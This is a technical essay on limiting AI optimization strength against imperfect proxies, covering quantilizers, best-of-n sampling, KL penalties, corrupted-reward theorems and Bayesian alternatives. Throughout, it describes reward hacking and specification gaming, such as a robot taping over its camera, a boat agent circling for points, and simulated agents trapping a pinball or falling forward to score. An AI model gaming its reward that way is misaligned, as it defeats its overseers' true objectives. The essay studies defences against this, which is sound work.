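# Adjusting an AI system's optimization strength during deployment

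## Optimization strength and the ways to set it

Many AI systems consider a range of possible actions or answers, estimate how good each one is, and favour those with high estimates. Designers choose how strongly the system favours them. A system with a weak preference behaves much like the people or models it imitates. As the preference gets stronger, the system increasingly picks whatever scores highest, including some options that score highly only because the estimate is wrong. Designers can fix the strength before release or let it vary while the system runs, as evidence about its situation builds up. Which approach is safer, and under what conditions, is an open problem in AI safety.

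*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) begins with a robot whose task is to keep a house clean. The *true objective* is the clean house the owner wants. Because cleanliness is hard to measure, suppose the designers use a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in such as how little dirt the robot's camera detects at the end of the day. The *reference distribution* is the range of things a human cleaner might do in an afternoon, weighted by how likely each is. For example, vacuuming is common, sweeping crumbs under the rug is rare, and taping over a camera is almost unheard of. *Optimization strength* is how far the robot's choices move away from that range and towards the best camera score. At low strength the robot cleans like a person, perhaps one having a good day, but at very high strength it tapes over its camera so that no dirt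 is detected.

Something similar to the taped lens example happened in a computer game. Everitt and colleagues describe how Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to race a boat. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that needed only a score 20% below the maximum would probably have had many winning routes to choose from.

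An AI with a modest goal can still optimize strongly. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose only task is to paint one car pink. A strong optimizer can go to absurd lengths to do this, because it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. Accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance does not rule out the absurd plans, since they also qualify, so the limit needs to be on how hard the system searches.

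### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to an observation about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Everitt and colleagues prefer a softer reading to the literal one, which would rule out every system that optimizes a score. In their reading, a reward remains a good measure as long as the agent does not pursue it too hard.

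How much optimization is too much depends on the kind of error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the simplest case, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the proxy, *G* the true objective and *ξ* the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of *G*, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the top-scoring options a higher proxy score goes with a *lower* true value. Putting tape over the lens is an error of this second kind, because it is very rare but scores higher than any amount of vacuuming.

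In such cases there is a *hacking threshold*, a strength setting beyond which the proxy score still rises but the true objective falls. Not every proxy has one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. It also notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target under ordinary behaviour does not show that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target. So a designer cannot find the threshold by watching the system behave normally.

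*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. Regressional failures come from noise in the measure. Causal failures occur when the proxy tracks something that correlates with quality without causing it. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length yields longer answers but not better ones. Extremal failures begin when optimization leaves the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Adversarial failures occur when an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Good behaviour at low optimization strength is therefore decent evidence about noise but very little evidence about extremal and adversarial failures.

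The regressional mechanism is known in auctions as the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an oil tract is worth, and the highest estimate, which wins, is likely to be too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Adding bidders makes the winning estimate more extreme, and groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four still made some of the predicted profit.

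A single decision-maker comparing options suffers the same effect. If three options are equally good and the estimates of their value are unbiased, with errors of one standard deviation, whoever picks the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations on average, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The disappointment shrinks as the differences in true value between the options grow. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the choice is right 73% of the time. When they are three apart, it is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. The disappointment also grows with the number of options, to about 2 standard deviations for thirty equally good ones and about 3.2 for a thousand. In these examples the decision-maker still does at least as well on average as by choosing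 at random, so the disappointment is not in itself a harm. The mistake is to expect the chosen option to be as good as its estimate.

In practice, the errors that matter are often more harmful than independent noise. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities, designing the simulation so that no method could beat random assignment. They optimized the assignment on a model estimated from past data and, as is usual in the field, used such models to evaluate the result. The estimated employment gains were around 60%. In their theoretical examples, the winner's curse persists even when the model is accurate on held-out data and the evaluation uses a separate sample, because a bias that is small across the historical decisions can become large across the different decisions that the optimizer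 selects. Estimates therefore become less trustworthy as optimization moves choices further from the reference distribution.

### Four strength settings and a common scale

A *strength setting* is the number that fixes optimization strength in a given method. The quantilizer's setting has the most explicit safety rationale. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented it in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). It ranks the actions in the reference distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each was in the reference distribution. At *q* = 1 it imitates the reference distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero its choice approaches the best-scoring action in that distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten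 one. A random draw is very likely safe, but a determined search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

Best-of-*n* is more common with language models. The system draws *n* answers from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means stronger optimization. A third setting is a temperature *T*. The system picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(score/*T*), so lowering *T* concentrates the choice on the top scores. The fourth is a penalty weight *β*, used when designers train the system to maximize its expected score minus *β* times its distance from the reference distribution. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recall in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/*β*) and rescales. The penalty weight therefore acts as a temperature,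 except that it adjusts the probabilities of the system's ordinary behaviour.

Randomness adds little safety if the agent randomizes over the wrong things. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a state with a falsely high reward. An agent that randomizes over actions ends up in the bad state most of the time because more actions lead there. Their quantilizer, which picks at random among high-reward states, splits its time evenly between the two.

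Comparing settings requires a common measure, usually the KL divergence, which is the distance that the penalty measures. If the system picks action *a* with probability *p*(*a*) and the reference distribution gives that action probability *r*(*a*), the KL divergence is the average of ln(*p*(*a*)/*r*(*a*)) over the system's own choices. It is zero when the system behaves exactly like the reference distribution, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

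Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the reference distribution. The logarithm of that ratio and the logarithm's average are therefore at most ln(1/*q*), which is about 4.6 nats at *q* = 0.01.

Many papers had used the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact divergence for best-of-*n*. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. The most the system can do is always return the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to exact when each answer is improbable, as with long texts, and *n* is not too large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees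 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

| Method | Setting | Highest possible KL divergence (nats) | Most that any one choice can gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | *q* = 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 times |
| Quantilizer | *q* = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 times |
| Quantilizer | *q* = 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 times |
| Best-of-*n* | *n* = 4 | 0.64 | 4 times |
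| Best-of-*n* | *n* = 16 | 1.84 | 16 times |
| Best-of-*n* | *n* = 100 | 3.62 | 100 times |

By this measure, best-of-16 is about as strong as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.16, and matching *q* = 0.01 takes about 270 draws. KL divergence is an average, so the last column adds the worst case. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can each make a given bad action a hundred times more likely, yet their divergences differ by about one nat. The last column also gives the quantilizer's safety guarantee, since it limits the expected harm to 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. A penalty weight *β* has no fixed row in such a table because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score while leaving *β* unchanged makes the optimization stronger.

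### When the setting may change

A designer can set any of these numbers in three ways. A *constant* setting never changes, so the cleaning robot runs at *q* = 0.1 in every house for as long as it works. A *schedule* changes the number according to a plan made in advance, such as *q* = 0.5 for the first month and 0.1 after that, regardless of what happens in that month. This relies on an assumption about what the robot will have learned by then, which the schedule doesn't check. A *responsive* setting depends on events. The robot might move to 0.1 only after the owner's inspections have agreed with the camera for several weeks, and go back to 0.5 when they stop agreeing.

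The theoretical case for having some limit is fairly strong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a capable enough agent maximizing an imperfect proxy does worse than the status quo unless the designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. It also shows that, for any amount of information about the true objective, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent does better than the status quo. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, establishes that a useful range exists but not where it ends in a given application.

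Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on optimization, both during and after training, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and loss of control over a general-purpose system would be irreversible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by contrast, predicts that uniformly weak optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts the system's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is sound. Neither paper measures the trade-off. A breaking point that nobody can locate in advance might still become detectable during use. Whether it does, and whether anyone can detect it before crossing it, depends on what kind of evidence emerges.

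Evidence about *how the world works* is the most plentiful. The cleaning robot learns which vases tip over and which stains need soap. Evidence about *how well the proxy fits the true objective* is scarcer. The owner gets it by looking under the rug and comparing what she finds with the camera score. Evidence about *the system itself* includes a smeared lens, a replaced component, or a record of overconfident forecasts. This kind is easy to overlook, but it determines how far to discount a high score. Someone who believes that the errors in Smith and Winkler's three equal estimates are half their real size will discount the winner by only half as much as they should.

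However much an agent learns about its environment, it may still be unable to tell which rewards are real. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that sees only its own, possibly corrupt, reward signal. In their example, a household robot gets maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. For every hypothesis about the true rewards, another hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations, with high and low rewards swapped and the corruption adjusted to match. Whatever the robot does, its average true rewards under the two hypotheses add up to one, so the better it does under one, the worse it does under the other. Even after mapping every room, it cannot tell whether the shower's reward is real or a false reading. To find out, it needs information about the shower from elsewhere, such as from a person in the kitchen. If at most *k*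 places give false readings, the robot can get the right answer by taking the majority of reports on the shower from more than 2*k* places.

The same authors ran a small experiment that bears on the question of a responsive setting. Their quantilizing agent uses a reward threshold *δ* instead of a fraction. It chooses at random among sources of reward that reach *δ*, so a higher threshold means stronger optimization. They tested it in grids with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four honest tiles worth 0.9. With one honest tile, the lowest threshold, 0.2, earned an average true reward of 0.378, compared with 0.133 at 0.5 and 0.049 at 0.8. The highest average came from 0.5 with two honest tiles and from 0.8 with four. Only the first ranking is clear, because the leading averages in the other two grids are too close to separate given the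 spread across 100 runs. Still, a threshold of 0.8 earned almost no true reward with one honest tile but did as well as any other threshold with four.

A designer would have had trouble choosing the right threshold beforehand. The formula that Everitt and colleagues derive for it gives 0.8 in all three grids. The formula requires the proportion of corrupt states, which the agent does not observe, and assumes that high-reward states are common, whereas most tiles in these grids give a reward of only 0.1. An agent could learn the tiles' rewards by exploring, but not the proportion of corrupt states, because that depends on how well the proxy matches the true objective. Everitt and colleagues leave open when a quantilizing agent could adapt *δ* as it interacts with its environment instead of using a preset threshold.

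## How much optimization a given amount of knowledge allows

A responsive setting needs a rule that turns evidence into a number. For the quantilizer, such a rule follows from Taylor's bound on its expected harm. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a* that the proxy objective leaves out. These harms can be unknown, but none may be negative. As before, *r*(*a*) is the action's probability under the reference distribution, and the quantilizer takes the action with probability at most *r*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of its probability of taking each action times *c*(*a*). Replacing each probability with *r*(*a*)/*q* cannot lower the sum, and the result is exactly 1/*q* times the expected harm under the reference distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most that amount.

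The proof assumes nothing about the costs except their sign, so the bound covers harms that the designer never thought of. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If another rule took some action with a probability above *r*(*a*)/*q*, it would break the bound in the case where all the cost came from that action. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability at or below *r*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible within those limits because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as they are allowed before moving on to lower-scoring ones.

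### From a cap on harm to a value of *q*

Suppose a designer accepts an expected harm of at most *C* per decision, and ordinary behaviour causes an expected harm of *h*. The bound guarantees that expected harm stays within *C* when *h*/*q* is at most *C*, so the smallest *q* with a guarantee is *h*/*C*. If an accident counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0, *C* and *h* are accident rates. A designer who wants *q* = 0.001 and an accident rate of at most 1% needs ordinary behaviour to cause accidents in at most 1 in 100,000 decisions.

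Showing that an accident rate is this low takes many trials. If each trial independently has probability *h* of an accident, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is about e^(−*hn*), which falls to 5% when *hn* is about 3. The designer therefore needs about 300,000 trials without an accident to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

| *q* | Highest base accident rate under a 1% cap | Accident-free trials needed (95% confidence) |
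|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

With fewer than 300 trials, the designer cannot show with 95% confidence that even plain imitation meets the cap. Beyond that, *q* can fall in inverse proportion to the number of trials. On the KL scale the returns diminish quickly, since each doubling of the number of trials allows 0.69 nats more optimization, whether it adds 300 trials or 100,000. A single accident raises the 95% upper limit on the expected number of accidents from 3.0 to 4.7, so one accident in 300,000 trials would raise the lowest allowable *q* from 0.001 to about 0.0016.

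These are trials of ordinary behaviour, such as a human cleaner's afternoons, and a designer could collect them all before release. A quantilizer's own record is far more informative. The top twentieth of the reference distribution is the better half of its top tenth, so an agent that moves from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.05 at most doubles its accident rate. If it has completed 600 accident-free trials at 0.1, its accident rate there is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, and its rate at 0.05 is therefore below 1%. An agent that starts from imitation and halves *q* after every 600 accident-free trials reaches *q* = 0.001 after ten halvings and about 6,000 trials, instead of 300,000. The 95% confidence holds for the whole sequence, because the agent can exceed the cap only by passing a stage where its accident rate is above 0.5%, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the first such stage that leads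 above the cap.

This argument supports changing the strength during use, but it has limits. Someone must notice each accident soon after it happens, because a harm that surfaces a year later would not stop the halving in time. Conditions must also stay the same from one stage to the next. And the procedure reveals danger only through accidents, which is tolerable for broken vases but not for harm that nobody can undo.

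### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an afternoon's cleaning has five steps, and at each step human cleaners pick a certain option one time in ten, independently of the other steps. Each option is harmless alone, but all five together leave bleach and ammonia mixing in a closed room. Humans produce this combination once in 100,000 afternoons. If each of these options makes up the top tenth of its step by proxy score, a robot that quantilizes each step at *q* = 0.1 picks each one 10 times as often as humans do, and so produces the combination every afternoon, 100,000 times as often.

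When harms add up across steps, the factor remains 10. A robot that risks breaking one dish at each step breaks at most ten times as many dishes as a human does. The factor can exceed 10 when a harm depends on a combination of steps, and a designer rarely knows in advance that no such harms exist.

One remedy is to quantilize whole afternoons instead of single steps, which restores the factor of 10 for every harm, including harms that result from several steps together. But the agent then has to rank complete plans, including its responses to whatever might happen. It could instead draw the plan one step at a time, adjusting the odds of each step to the steps already taken so that the finished plan has the right probability, but computing those odds is about as hard as ranking the plans. Otherwise, to keep the overall factor at 10, the designer must weaken the optimization at each step. Five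 steps can each use *q* = 0.63, but a hundred steps can each use only *q* = 0.98, which is barely distinguishable from imitation. An agent's strength setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many linked decisions it will make.

Taylor's result also depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Without it, ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and the two may cancel out in the average. Carey extends the result to this case. If the average hidden loss of ordinary behaviour is at most *k* and no action has a hidden benefit above *c*, the quantilizer's hidden loss is at most (*k* + (1 − *q*)*c*)/*q*. Suppose that nine in ten ordinary actions bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth brings a hidden loss of 9, so that the average is zero. If the harmful tenth has the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses only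 those actions and loses 9 every time, which is the maximum the formula allows.

Carey also shows that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating ordinary behaviour or maximizing the proxy, never from a *q* in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The quantilizer suits tasks where the proxy may overstate an action's value by a lot but understates it by little.

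### When some rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues give a threshold formula for a related question, in which the designer knows an upper limit on the number of places with false rewards. Their paper uses *q* for that number, not for a quantilizer's fraction, so the share of places with false rewards is *s* here.

After exploring, the agent settles in a random place among those that reach its threshold *δ*. The assumption that high rewards are common means that at least a share 1 − *δ* of all places qualifies. In the worst case, every corrupt place qualifies but has a true reward of zero. The agent then lands on a corrupt place with probability at most *s*/(1 − *δ*), and otherwise earns at least *δ*. Its average true reward is therefore at least *δ*(1 − *s*/(1 − *δ*)). Raising *δ* increases the first factor but shrinks the second, because corrupt places can make up a larger share of those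 that qualify. Setting *δ* = 1 − √*s* maximizes this bound and guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √*s*)². The regret, meaning the shortfall from an agent that knows the true rewards, is then at most 1 − (1 − √*s*)².

In a house with 1,000 places, up to ten may give false readings, so *s* = 1%. The threshold is then 0.90 and the regret is at most 0.19. If the owner finds and repairs nine of the ten, *s* falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to 0.968, and the regret bound drops to about 0.06. At *s* = 0.01%, the threshold would be 0.99 and the bound 0.02. Cutting *s* a hundredfold therefore lowers the regret bound only about tenfold.

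By the same formula, if the owner believes the share is 0.1% when it is really 1%, the agent uses a threshold of 0.968 and its regret bound is 0.34, compared with 0.19 at the correct threshold. If the owner believes the share is 1% when it is really 0.1%, the agent uses a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.968, and the bound is 0.11 instead of 0.06. Being ten times too confident therefore raises the bound by about three times as much as being ten times too cautious. Once the true share exceeds about 3%, the threshold chosen for 0.1% guarantees nothing, so an agent that adapts *δ* should require more evidence to raise it than to lower it.

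The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every place, never gets trapped, and can stay wherever it likes. Everitt and colleagues say the last assumption is typically false in practice. They give a version that doesn't need it, in which the agent samples among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of places. This version requires estimating the value of every stationary policy (a fixed rule for acting in each place), and they present it for theoretical purposes only.

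### Deriving *q* from the error of the proxy

Both rules so far start from a count of accidents or corrupt places. A designer might more easily measure how far the proxy scores differ from careful human judgments on a sample of ordinary actions. *Another view of quantilizers* uses this kind of knowledge, assuming that the proxy overestimates the true objective by at most *k* on average across the reference distribution. Under that assumption, the choice rule with the best worst-case true value is a quantilizer for some *q*, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result.

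Suppose, for example, that the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction *q* then has an average proxy score of 1 − *q*/2. By Taylor's argument, with overestimation as the cost, the average error there is at most *k*/*q*. The guaranteed true value is therefore 1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*, which is highest at *q* = √(2*k*). With an average overestimate of *k* = 0.02, the best setting is *q* = 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, while imitation (*q* = 1) would guarantee only 0.48. Reducing *k* to 0.005 allows *q* = 0.1 and a guarantee of 0.9. If *k* exceeds 0.5, the agent should not act.

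The square root appears here for the same reason as in the corrupt-reward theorem. In both, stronger optimization brings diminishing gains and a growing worst-case error, and the best setting is where the two balance. Under a fixed cap on harm, *q* is instead directly proportional to the base accident rate, because the designer optimizes as strongly as the cap allows. A designer without such a rule has little basis for choosing *q*, since the best value may be 0.1 in one situation and 0.001 in another that looks much the same.

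A more ambitious version of this idea replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution, learned from human judgments, over possible true objectives. The designer then needs a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on how badly a learned model does on average on new cases of the familiar kind. Here the bound limits how low a probability the model assigns, on average, to the true values of ordinary behaviours. The standard way to get such a bound is to test the model on examples held back from training and add a margin for sampling error.

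Moving from ordinary behaviour to selected behaviour can multiply this average error by up to 1/*q*, if the error is measured so that it is never negative. For each candidate rule, the designer works out how it would do under the worst true objective that the enlarged limit allows, then chooses the rule with the best worst case. With a more accurate model, fewer objectives fall within the limit and the chosen rule optimizes harder. This rule is often exactly a quantilizer. In some cases it also avoids the very highest estimates, because the model is least certain about them.

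The available bounds are loose. One theoretical bound for a classifier of handwritten digits limits its error to about 16%, while its true error is estimated at 1.8%. If a proxy's error bound were loose by the same factor of nine, the square-root rule would set *q* three times larger than the real error requires. This would waste performance, but the guarantee would still hold. A worse problem is that the bound holds only for the kind of behaviour that the designer sampled, so a test set from last year provides little information about the proxy's error in a house full of new appliances.

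In this design, the distribution over objectives stays fixed throughout deployment. The agent acts more cautiously in unfamiliar situations because the model is less certain there, but the agent doesn't learn from what happens, so its caution in a given situation never changes. Adjusting that caution would require collecting new judgments, retraining the model and recomputing the rule. Researchers have since used similar reasoning to derive the number of samples in best-of-*n* from the measured error of a language model's reward model.

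### A test in three simulated games

Carey presented an early experimental test of quantilization at the SafeML workshop in 2019, using three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true objective. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, while the true objective was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which scores points indefinitely.

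Humans supplied the reference distribution through 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction *q*, for values of *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared them with a network that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy.

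All three maximizers gamed their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger *q* gained little over it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true for the maximizers in every task but for imitation only in Hopper.

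The pattern also differs from the theory, which offers a guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the trick can lower the true score but nothing hidden can raise it. The amount of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the attempts is about 38 games for Hopper but only nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball, so the smallest *q* also left the network with very little to imitate. In Hopper, forward lean was correlated with good performance among the human players, which made the proxy useful over the range that the quantilizer searched. The experiment is weak evidence about quantilizers in general because it used five training runs per setting and small networks in two of the tasks. It also did not vary *q* during use. Training a quantilizer on a realistic task remains difficult, and a discussion in Forethought's newsletter describes how to do it as an open problem.

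### Whether a Bayesian agent needs a strength setting

All these rules treat optimization strength as separate from the agent's beliefs. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that this separation is unnecessary, because maximizing expected utility in the ordinary way can work well if the agent accounts for all its uncertainty and knowledge. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the possible true objectives and picks the action with the highest average value across them, rather than trusting a single proxy.

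An agent like this becomes bolder as it learns, without anyone adjusting a parameter. Suppose it maximizes expected value and can choose a familiar action worth exactly 1 or an unfamiliar one that a noisy measurement puts at 5. It believes that unfamiliar actions are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. The standard Bayesian estimate of the unfamiliar action's value is then 5/(1 + 3²) = 0.5, so the agent takes the familiar action. If three independent measurements average 5, the error variance of that average is 3 instead of 9, the estimate rises to 5/(1 + 3) = 1.25, and the agent chooses the unfamiliar action.

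The same calculation removes the winner's curse, provided that the beliefs are right. *AISC team report*, from the AI Safety Camp research programme, explains that an agent that maximizes the expected true value is not disappointed on average, because the objective it faces comes from the same distribution that it averages over. The report adds that this is true according to the agent's best knowledge, and the dispute is about this qualification.

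If the agent in the example wrongly believes that its measurement has an error of 1 instead of 3, a single reading leads it to value the unfamiliar action at 2.5 instead of 0.5, so it gives up a guaranteed 1 to take it. More readings can make the problem worse if they all come from one smeared camera and share the same error, but the agent treats them as independent. After a hundred such readings, it values the action at about 4.6, although it has learned nothing new since the first. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* retracts its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and concludes that it does not fully defeat even this mildest form.

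Everitt and colleagues prove a more extreme result about a Bayesian agent that treats displayed rewards only as evidence and maximizes the expected *true* reward. Even in the easy environments of their quantilization theorem, this agent can do almost as badly as possible. With 1,000 places, two of them corrupt, its regret can reach 0.999, while the quantilizing agent's is at most about 0.09. The Bayesian agent cannot find out which places are corrupt, so after exploring, it settles on the place whose displayed reward its prior beliefs favour most. If that place is corrupt, it stays there forever. The quantilizing agent chooses at random among many places, so it will probably miss the two corrupt ones.

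This comparison favours the quantilizer because it considers only worst cases. The Bayesian agent, by definition, does at least as well as any other when results are averaged over possible worlds according to its own beliefs. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how likely errors in the proxy are to coincide with the agent's favourite options. If the errors were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help. But in the boat race and taped camera examples they coincide exactly, because the errors made those options attractive.

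*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a later defence of the Bayesian position, concedes that the problem remains if the designers leave out key variables. It cites Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extremes. But it also makes a good argument against separate limits. Anyone who has a reason to expect a conservative rule to help can put that reason into the agent's beliefs, and the agent can then weigh it against other gains instead of obeying a blanket restriction.

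This is correct for reasons that the designer can state. If she knows that cameras smear, the agent's model should include that fact. But she may also suspect that the list of possible objectives is incomplete without knowing what is missing, and that suspicion is hard to express as a probability distribution over the same list. Instead of a list, Taylor's bound requires a reference distribution and a limit on the harm that ordinary behaviour causes, which a designer can check by watching people clean. Some designs fall between these two approaches and have the agent reason over a set of world-models instead of one set of probabilities.

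Uncertainty does not always make an expected-utility maximizer cautious. If it thinks an unknown substance on the floor is as likely to be good as bad, the expected value of stepping in it is zero, so the agent will step in it to save two seconds. It would have to be risk-averse to avoid the substance. According to the Forethought discussion, an agent can be risk-averse and still maximize expected utility if each further gain is worth less to it than the last.

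### Which errors a method guards against

A limit on optimization is often the best response to some worst-case problem. In machine learning, a *regularizer* is a term that penalizes extreme solutions, usually to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) shows that one widely used kind of regularized classifier is exactly equivalent to a classifier built to withstand disturbances in its data. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) describe similar results that hold for other statistical methods under certain conditions. Being optimal for a worst-case problem therefore does little to recommend the quantilizer unless that problem resembles the one the designer faces.

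Quantilizing and the KL penalty are each the best defence against an adversary who attaches hidden costs to actions, but the two adversaries work under different limits. The quantilizer's adversary must keep the average cost across ordinary behaviour below some *k*. The adversary facing an agent with KL penalty weight *β* must keep the average of exp(cost/*β*) at or below 1, which restricts large costs far more severely. If humans take an action one time in a million, the first adversary can give it a hidden cost of 1,000 when *k* = 0.001, while the second can give it at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14, when *β* = 1.

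A KL penalty is a reasonable defence when rare actions are somewhat worse than they look. If one of them might be a thousand times worse, the penalty's guarantee no longer applies, and the designer needs to limit how much more likely the system is than a human to take any single action. Some combinations of imitation and optimization don't impose this limit. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, an algorithm can incur an unlimited hidden loss if it adds a score for human-likeness to the proxy and then picks the action with the highest total. This is because it puts all its probability on one action that a human would almost never take exactly.

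## Choosing the strength when a language model answers

A language model can give many different answers to the same question, so a designer can change the optimization strength without retraining the model by changing how the system chooses among several answers. The proxy objective is usually a *reward model*, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict how good an answer is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses three ways of choosing.

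### Three ways to choose among drafts

Best-of-*n* depends only on how the drafts rank, so each score can be replaced with its percentile among the model's ordinary answers. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile, and the best of *n* drafts lands on average at *n*/(*n* + 1). That is the 50th percentile for one draft, the 67th for two, the 80th for four and the 99th for ninety-nine. The first extra draft has a large effect, and best-of-*n* has no setting between one draft and two.

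Soft best-of-*n* also draws *n* answers, but then picks one by the temperature rule, with probability proportional to exp(*λ* × score), where *λ* is 1/*T*. At *λ* = 0 the system returns an ordinary answer, and as *λ* grows it approaches best-of-*n*. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Best-of-four always returns the last. With *λ* = 5, soft best-of-four returns it 62% of the time and the third answer 30% of the time. This gives finer control than best-of-*n*, but requires choosing *λ* as well as *n*.

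Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, *μ*. The system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, adds one to get *n*, and runs best-of-*n*. The average number of drafts is *μ* + 1, which need not be whole. At *μ* = 0.1, for example, the system writes only one draft, and so answers as it normally would, about 90% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues show that this rule closely approximates the exact solution for a KL penalty. When both reach the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher. The exact solution is impractical to sample from, because choosing each word would require summing over every possible continuation. Best-of-Poisson gives nearly the same result as training with a KL penalty, so a designer can try many penalty weights without training a model for each.

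### Finding the hacking threshold

Suppose that answers are good if the reward model ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The highest-ranked of *n* drafts is good with probability 0.9^*n* − 0.5^*n*. That probability is 40% for one draft, 56% for two, 60% for three, 59% for four and 35% for ten, so the hacking threshold is three drafts.

Khalaf and colleagues show in their main theorem that this shape is typical. As *n* or *μ* increases, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

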